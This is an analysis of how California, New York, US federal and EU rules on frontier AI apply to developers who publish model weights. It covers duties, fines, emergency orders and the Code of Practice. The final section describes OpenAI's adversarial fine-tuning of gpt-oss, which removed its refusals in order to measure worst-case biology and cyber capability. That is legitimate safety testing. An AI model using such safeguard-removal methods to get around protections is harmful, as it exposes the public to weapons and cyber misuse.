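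The exclusion does not cover a company that builds a free model into a commercial product. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that companies that deploy modified models are liable under the directive, but acknowledges that liability rules leave non-commercial misuse largely unaddressed.

### Shielding developers from lawsuits

A legislature could reduce developers' legal risk from publishing weights by limiting their liability in advance. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients, provided the developers publish technical information about their models. That protection would do little for a publisher if someone used its model in a cyberattack, because the attacker would not be a professional serving a client.

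Vaccines are a precedent for a broader liability shield. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that protecting manufacturers from lawsuits revived the American vaccine market. That protection came with a compensation programme for injured people. If developers were shielded without such a programme, victims of an attack with an open model could sue only the attacker, and they might have no practical way to do so.

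Lawmakers could also protect developers from liability if they comply with safety regulations. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge caution, since courts normally treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, and regulations can fall behind the technology. But protection that required developers to test the model before release and disclose the results would be particularly useful for open weights. The publisher would know its legal position before making a release it could not reverse, and it would have less reason to avoid looking for dangers. The value of this protection would depend heavily on whether the tests covered modified copies as well as the model as released.

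## US laws that ask for disclosure instead of prevention

SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent harm, and the disputes over modified copies and reasonable care both arose from that duty. A legislature can avoid most of these disputes by instead requiring developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report what goes wrong. California took this approach in 2025, and New York copied much of it in 2026. A developer that publishes its weights can comply with nearly every duty in those two laws, but a federal bill from July 2026 also includes powers that could stop a release.

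### From the veto to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The next month, Scott Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations.

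The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the July draft of the bill "light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The draft set no standard for safety plans, and developers only had to explain whether and how they assessed and reduced the risks. It required a plan for monitoring incidents only to the extent that the developer controlled the model. A developer whose release would pose a catastrophic risk had to explain why it was releasing the model anyway.

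The committee proposed yearly outside audits from 2030. It also wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down the models under their control, but stressed that they would not need that ability. Newsom signed SB 53 without either provision on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires of a publisher

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the final text, under which a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights clearly fits that description, so the law covers open release, but it does not treat open release as a separate danger.

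SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of its duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is well below the compute threshold. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier might also pose catastrophic risks one day and require further laws. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, taking the open-source community's views into account.

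A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely directed a model while breaking into a power company, the incident would probably fall outside the definition. This helps publishers, who have no good safeguard against such use.

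The exception for publicly available information is narrower than SB 1047's. The information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, meaning any broadly trained general-purpose model, whereas SB 1047 ruled out only covered models and their derivatives as sources.

Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they set danger thresholds, test models against them, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and review the results before release. A developer that publishes its weights can do all of this. The framework's cybersecurity section covers only "unreleased" weights, so developers don't have to secure weights that are already public. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models, and publishing weights doesn't make this harder.

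Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. A model card, the description that developers commonly post with a model, can satisfy this duty. Developers report only on versions they deploy themselves, so the original developer owes no new report when someone else fine-tunes its model.

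Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include catastrophic harm and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A developer that publishes its model's weights can comply because it only has to report incidents it discovers. But this also means the state will probably learn less about open models than about closed ones, whose developers keep records of use. The law also leaves unclear when a heavily modified copy stops being one of the developer's own models.

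The duty most likely to trouble a publisher of model weights is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company said its published model cannot help with a biological weapon because it refuses such requests, while knowing that anyone can remove the refusals for a few hundred dollars, it would have trouble using the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company could avoid this problem by disclosing that the refusals can be removed, and the law would still let it publish the model.

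Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of one year's revenue. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish basic reports and notify the state of incidents. The law does not give the state power to block a release.

### How New York removed its release ban

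New York's legislature first tried to combine disclosure with prevention. The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and forbade them to deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from an unconventional weapon or from a model committing a serious crime on its own.

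Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's sponsor in the state Senate, compared safeguards to seat belts and airbags in a statement on the bill's passage (Gounardes, 2025). The comparison suits closed models better than open ones, because someone who removes an open model's refusals may endanger everyone else, while a driver who removes seat belts mainly endangers the people in the car.

The June text did offer publishers a more specific defence than SB 1047 had. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if three conditions held:

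- its own activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

A publisher can easily foresee that somebody will remove a model's refusals. It would have a much stronger argument that a mass-casualty attack was a possible but not a probable consequence of release. The third condition would have favoured a publisher that had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. A court would still have had to decide whether keeping the weights private counted as a security measure that the publisher should have taken.

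Incident reporting would have been awkward for publishers of open weights. Developers would have had 72 hours to report events such as malicious use of the weights or a critical failure of controls "limiting the ability to modify a frontier model", if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. A publisher might have had to report each copy it found on a public site that had been altered to remove refusals. The state could have sought an injunction, or fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

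Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She agreed on amendments with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York Assembly's version of the amending bill replaces the entire June article with a new one that contains neither the release ban nor the safeguard duty. The new article adopts California's narrower definition of an incident, under which an altered copy alone is not enough. Its section on violations provides for fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but not for injunctions.

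The remaining requirements are close to those of SB 53, with a few additions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk topic. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must help pay for the office that oversees them. A publisher of open weights can do all of this, but New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, so the details may change.

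### Audits in Illinois and in the federal bill

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits starting in 2028. If those audits check a developer against its own plan, as the audits proposed for SB 53 would have done, publishing weights would not prevent the developer from passing. An auditor can inspect test records and interview staff without knowing where every copy of the weights went.

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) combines audits of that kind with a more demanding review. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text, sorts developers into three tiers:

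- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million of revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish and follow a framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion of revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

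A well-funded company that gives its models away and earns only $60 million would avoid SB 53's heavier duties but not the federal ones. However, the Commerce Department could only raise the thresholds, so it couldn't lower the compute figure to cover efficient open models such as Kimi K2.5, no matter how capable they became.

The yearly audit determines whether the developer has kept to its framework. The verifier has the harder task of deciding whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The benefits of release would therefore officially count, a point SB 1047 left open.

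The federal test may even be more lenient than negligence. In the invented example of a $10 billion disaster, publishing the model was negligent if it was worth only $3 million more to society than paid access. But if the model's total benefits were $100 million, they would outweigh the $9 million expected loss from publishing, and the published model could pass the federal test. A verifier might still ask whether publishing was worthwhile compared with paid access, and the bill does not specify which comparison to make.

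Verifiers would have reasons to be strict with publishers. The Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the verifier had spotted the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. Nobody can correct such a mistake once the weights are public, so a cautious verifier might recommend keeping them private.

The bill requires the developer to state how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations, but does not clearly require the developer to accept them. It also requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. That clause may cover only the verifiers' own failings, but under a broad reading it could make a recommendation not to publish binding.

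### How the federal bill treats published weights

The FRONTIER Act lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can count as a substantial modification of a model, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that has sold access to a model for six months and then decides to publish the weights would not need anyone's permission, but it would have to issue another transparency report covering any such assessment.

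The definition of an incident causes more difficulty. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights or modification of them counts only if it leads to death or injury. The federal bill has no such condition. On a literal reading, a publisher whose licence forbids users to remove safeguards has 72 hours to report an unauthorised modification once it learns that someone has removed them, and faces a fine of up to $1 million for each day it fails to. A publisher whose licence allows any modification would have nothing to report. As drafted, the clause therefore gives publishers a reason to forbid less, though it may be aimed at theft from a company's servers.

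### What an emergency order could stop

The bill's strongest power lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or its release, if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, and then a final order for 90 days. Each renewal of a final order requires a new finding of imminent risk.

The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, a foreseeable and material risk that exists today would qualify. The Secretary can also limit an order to "particular means or channels of access", and so could forbid a company to publish weights while letting it continue to sell access.

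If a model's refusals are its only protection, such an order might be renewed for as long as the danger lasted. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a ban on dangerous open models, though each order would cover one model and require evidence about it. The developer could seek a hearing within the department, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence. Except for constitutional claims, the developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed.

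The Secretary would have to act before release but might not know in time, because the developer may publish its transparency report with the weights. A very large developer's verifier must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. Smaller developers have no verifier, and their audits and incident reports might not reveal a planned release.

An order could do much less once other people have copies of the model. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts with them. The developer would have to take down its download page, and a site that kept hosting the files for the developer might also have to comply. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over a 45-day provisional order, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

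The order also covers fine-tuned or merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its output, but this clause does not bind any additional people. Someone who has no connection to the developer, works alone and has already downloaded the weights could keep using them without violating the order. The Secretary could issue a separate order against someone who modified the model only if that party was itself a frontier developer.

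### State laws and the November redraft

The bill would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. A plain ban on releasing unreasonably risky models does not clearly fall within any of these areas. The bill might therefore displace the state laws that publishers can obey while leaving room for a law like SB 1047, although courts could find that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme.

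Trahan has been rewriting the bill, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, require more incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may proceed without him. Any version will need to be reintroduced in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Her version would give states clearer permission to adopt stricter duties, including duties that burden open release more heavily.

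The table compares the main duties in the California, New York and federal texts.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Can a publisher of weights comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with federal minimum requirements | Yes, if the plan promises no control over others' copies |
| Publish a report with each release | Yes | No, but keep test records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
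| Report incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes, for those it learns of |
| Undergo outside review | No | No | No | Yearly audit; the largest also need a verifier | Yes, but a verifier may oppose publication |
| Meet a legal standard for safeguards | No | Yes | No | No direct duty | Uncertain where the duty exists |
| Withhold a risky model | No | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | Only under an emergency order | Yes, by not publishing |
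| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | |

### When a published promise becomes binding

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty to prevent harm. If a company writes in its framework that it will not publish a model whose safeguards fail under fine-tuning, and does so anyway, the state can fine it.

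The more common danger for companies that publish weights may be carelessly copying a closed developer's framework. Such a framework might promise to monitor use and suspend abusive customers. A company that made the same promise for all its models would break it as soon as it published the weights of one, because it could not monitor or cut off people running their own copies. It can avoid this by writing separate rules for published models, such as a worst-case fine-tuning test before release and a capability level above which it keeps the weights private.

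Both states also let a company revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could probably weaken a rule, release the model the next day and justify the change later. The justification might embarrass the developer, but neither state sets a minimum level of safety that the framework must meet. Companies also have a reason to promise little in the first place.

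SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so the victim of an attack could sue the developer for negligence and cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. The possible damages are far larger than the $1 million fine.

The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for developers to escape their promises, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for their frameworks and the government could ask a court to order compliance. Developers could still publish model weights if the department required them to test modified versions of a model. If it instead required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release, no one who published weights could comply, and the regulation would turn a disclosure law into a de facto ban on open release. The bill does not direct the department to do this, but it contains no protection for open release that would clearly prevent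 it.

Open-model advocates seem to have said much less about these laws than about SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 53's main opponents as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress and a coalition, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, that wanted amendments. All are business groups, though Chamber of Progress had used the open-source argument against SB 1047. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act. The relative quiet from open-model advocates may mean that open developers can live with disclosure, or that few of them have yet trained a model large enough for the laws to cover.

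## The European Union's safety duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to SB 1047 than any American law in force. It requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their largest general-purpose models, even if they publish the weights. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This promise resembles the proposed release bans that failed in California and New York.

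### Two tiers of model

Since 2 August 2025, anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document how they built and tested it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market, even if it is free to download. The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the repository, so these duties apply to Moonshot even though it is based in China.

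Developers who release the model as open source do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, provide information to other companies, or appoint a representative. The Commission reasons that published weights, with information about the model's architecture and use, already provide much of the transparency the Act is meant to ensure. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because weights reveal little about that data.

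The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. At the prices used earlier, that is about $14 million of chip time. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times as much compute, though Meta has until August 2027 to make it comply because it came out before the duties applied. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls below the threshold. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, so the EU can regulate efficient open models that SB 53 does not cover.

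A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. A publisher that had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data could therefore cite the filter as evidence that it was managing the risk, but probably not as grounds for removing the model from the systemic-risk tier.

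Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers in the top tier to test their models, including adversarially, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that these additional duties cover open-source models, and that providers must notify the Commission when they develop a model with systemic risk.

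### What counts as open source

A model qualifies for the exemption in the lower tier only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A company loses the exemption if it allows only research use, or if it requires a separate licence for products with more than a certain number of users. Much of the industry uses the term "open source" more loosely. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama and Mistral Large as examples of models that developers class as open source despite restrictions on commercial use.

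The Commission does allow some safety restrictions. A licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, and the publisher may verify who downloads the model, as long as neither measure unfairly discriminates between people.

The provider also must not make money from access to the model. It cannot charge businesses while letting academics use the model for free, require users to buy support, or offer the model only on its own website and charge for access or show advertising there. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data solely for security. The provider may sell optional services, including premium versions, so a company that publishes weights and also sells access to the model on its own servers can probably keep the exemption.

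The exemption reduces paperwork, which may not be enough to change many release decisions. In Qiu and colleagues' economic model, a developer with a strong model generally prefers to keep it closed even without regulation, because subscriptions earn more. If that is right, a company's decision not to publish its best model is weak evidence that the Act deterred it.

### From testing to the decision to release

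The Code's safety chapter applies only to the top tier. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, with no separate set for open models. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, chaired one of the working groups. The table shows how the main measures apply to a developer that publishes its weights.

| Measure in the Code | Can a publisher of weights carry it out? |
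|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and report to the regulator | Yes |
| Test the model and have outsiders test it | Yes, but the tests must allow for what others can do with the weights |
| Filter the training data | Yes |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Yes, but others can remove the refusals |
| Screen requests and answers | Only on its own servers |
| Give access in stages | Only until it publishes the weights |
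| Protect the weights from theft | Yes, and the duty ends at publication |
| Monitor use | Fully on its own servers, otherwise through public sources and reports |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, for those it learns of |
| Withdraw or recall the model | It can stop offering the model, but cannot retrieve copies |

A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and, within five business days of approval, send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

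The developer then identifies the model's risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of the model. Z.ai's framework for open models leaves loss of control to a companion framework because Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. The Code makes no such exception for open models. It also lists "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of risk, so the developer has to consider the effect of publishing the weights from the start.

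The testing rules require more of developers who publish their models' weights, although the rules do not mention open weights. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers the developer is worried about. Attackers can fine-tune a model whose weights are published, so testers must be able to do so too. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most tests.

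Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies if the developer searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The other applies if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that passed the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. A developer could compare a new open model with its own previous open model, but it would struggle to use a closed one, because publishing the weights removes many of the safeguards that made the closed model acceptable.

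The most important commitment for open release is that a signatory will proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The Code lets each developer set its own levels of acceptable risk, mainly in terms of measurable capabilities, but the developer has to justify them to the AI Office.

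The developer must also leave a safety margin in case people bypass or disable its safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights and relies on the model's refusals needs an especially wide margin. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available data cannot fully settle. A developer with inconclusive test results would therefore find publishing harder to justify than under the American disclosure laws. The Code does not require the developer to count the benefits of release, as the federal FRONTIER Act would require of its verifiers.

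### How robust the safeguards have to be

The Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer releases the model. This clause matters most to the argument about a de facto ban, and it has two plausible readings.

On the lenient reading, a publisher has to install the best safeguards that open release allows. The strict reading requires safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, because publishing exposes the model to it. This reading seems better supported, since Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret every measure by the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and an easily removed safeguard does little for that aim.

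Under the strict reading, a publisher could not rely on the model's refusals. Filtering the training data might be a robust enough safeguard for biology, but no known safeguard would be enough for cyberattacks. However, the Code requires only "appropriate" safeguards, which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A publisher therefore doesn't need robust safeguards to release a model that is not dangerous even after determined fine-tuning.

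The Code's examples of safeguards include staged access, such as "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A developer could sell access for several months, learn how people misuse the model, and then decide whether to publish the parameters. Özcan and colleagues similarly recommend that openness depend on demonstrated safety. The delay is a considerable drawback when open models trail the frontier by only a few months and a rival may publish first.

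The developer also sends the AI Office a report, due by the day of release, in which it justifies its decision, describes the limits of its safeguards and sets out what would make the justification fail. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim one with its reasons for proceeding.

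Under one commitment, signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, and not at all if a more capable model is already available for download. Each strong open release therefore also relaxes this duty for other companies with weaker models.

### After publication

Samwald and colleagues allow for the limits on what a publisher can see of how its model is used. The Code requires "appropriate" monitoring and gives examples, which developers must consider, though they need not adopt all of them. A publisher can run a reporting channel, pay people who find flaws, and search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. If the company also runs a chatbot based on the model, it must monitor the model there, which gives it some idea of how people misuse the published version.

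Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the released model, and the Code lists publishing the weights as one way to do this. The evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards. A publisher with an internal version that never refuses would presumably share it with them privately.

A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that publishes its model's weights might learn this late or never, although the Code requires it to check police reports, news and social media, and to tell companies that modify the model how to report problems.

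The developer must then explain the cause of the incident, including what the user typed and how any safeguards failed. A developer that has released its model's weights will often lack this information, but it only has to report "to the best of their knowledge".

Follow-up may be harder. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to mitigate the related risk. If dangerous copies of the model were still circulating, the AI Office might not accept that the developer had mitigated the risk, and the developer could then have to keep sending updates indefinitely.

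A similar problem arises if a published model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. The developer must update its risk report, but this doesn't change the copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission justifies its one-third rule for modifiers partly by saying that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals.

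### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list.

Several signatories have published weights, including OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral, so at least some publishers find the Code acceptable. They may still have to change a good deal to comply. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues noted that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type, with no further testing of capabilities.

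Meta refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reports. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. His complaint was about the Code as a whole, not open weights in particular. It has some basis, because the Code expressly requires providers to withhold a model, while Article 55 of the Act requires them to mitigate risks without expressly requiring this.

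Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. A company that hasn't signed has to show the AI Office by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission expects to send such companies more requests for information and for access to their models. In theory, a publisher could use this route to propose a different test for release, such as one that weighs the benefits, but it would be less sure that the Commission would agree.

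### What the Commission can do

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, request changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore pay up to €3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. For companies with a turnover below €500 million the maximum is €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €60 million could be fined a quarter of its annual turnover.

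The official text in the European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and make any commitments offered there binding. A recital in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, lists such requests among the ways to enforce the duties and gives providers procedural rights against them.

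The Commission does not appear to have taken any public action against a provider of open weights in its first months with these powers. It promised in its guidelines to work collaboratively and in stages, so it may well have handled any early cases privately. It is too soon to treat the lack of public action as approval of the models published so far.

### Whether the Act could stop only the open release

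The Act could probably stop a company from publishing a model that it could lawfully sell access to. In the invented example from earlier, the expected loss was $1 million if the developer sold access with safeguards and $9 million if it published the weights. If the developer's framework treated any expected loss above $5 million as unacceptable, publishing the weights would break its commitment under the Code, but selling access would not. Publishing would probably also breach the duty to mitigate risk under Article 55, unless the developer could justify the release in some other way.

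If the developer had set its limit at $10 million, its own framework would allow publication. The Commission would then have to show that the limit was too high or that the developer had underestimated the risk.

EU law generally requires regulators to choose the least restrictive measure that works. For a closed model, that might be stricter account checks. Such checks would not affect downloaded copies of an open model, so the least restrictive measure that works might be to keep the weights private. The Commission's power to "restrict" a model's availability seems broad enough to forbid downloads but still allow paid access.

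A publisher would have a reasonable defence if equally capable open models already existed. The Code describes the risks from weapons and cyberattacks largely in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers" for attackers or increasing the harm they can do, and one more model with the same capabilities may do neither. This defence would be of little use for the most capable open model to date, whose release is also the most likely to worry the Commission.

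A restriction would achieve little unless the Commission imposed it before the model was published. The Commission learns from the developer's notification that a large model is coming, but it may not receive the developer's full case for release until the day of release or later. Recalling an open model at that point would remove only the official download.

The Act also applies only to the EU market. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, a company that later builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the provider instead. It is less clear whether a licence term would be enough to exclude the EU when people there can still download the files. If a licence term is enough, the Act might lead a developer to publish everywhere except the EU.

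## Testing before release as the condition for publishing

The EU's Code requires signatories to test a model with methods as strong as an attacker's before they decide whether to release it. In the United States, testing has become the main proposal of people who want neither to ban open weights nor to exempt them. A developer or outside evaluator would change the model as an attacker would, measure how dangerous it becomes, and allow publication if the result is acceptable. Nobody would have to promise that safeguards will last, because testers assume that attackers will remove them.

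### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous capabilities before it published the model's weights in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the released version, while a determined attacker would use a modified one. They instead fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

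They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving the answers its trainer wants. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

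For biology, the team trained the model to search the web while it worked on specialist tasks. In one set of tasks, it had to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had planted in laboratory protocols. The training made the clearest difference on a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Human experts score about 20 per cent on this test, and the fine-tuned version beat them. The published version scores about zero because it refuses to answer, so an evaluator who tested only that version would have missed this ability. The fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

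For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions and tested it on harder ones. It improved so little that the gain may have been chance. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it got hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

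Wallace and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned model with closed and open-weight models. The closed model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average.

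The open models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of the four in biology, though often by a small margin, and on most tests some existing open model did about as well as gpt-oss had before the hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI published the weights after its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

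This is much better evidence for a release than a refusal rate, but it is an estimate of what one company could get out of the model in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their software tools simple. They also did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers may find better methods later. But the team did not fine-tune the rival open models either, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them.

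### Risk compared with what already exists

The comparison with other open models was meant to estimate marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well.

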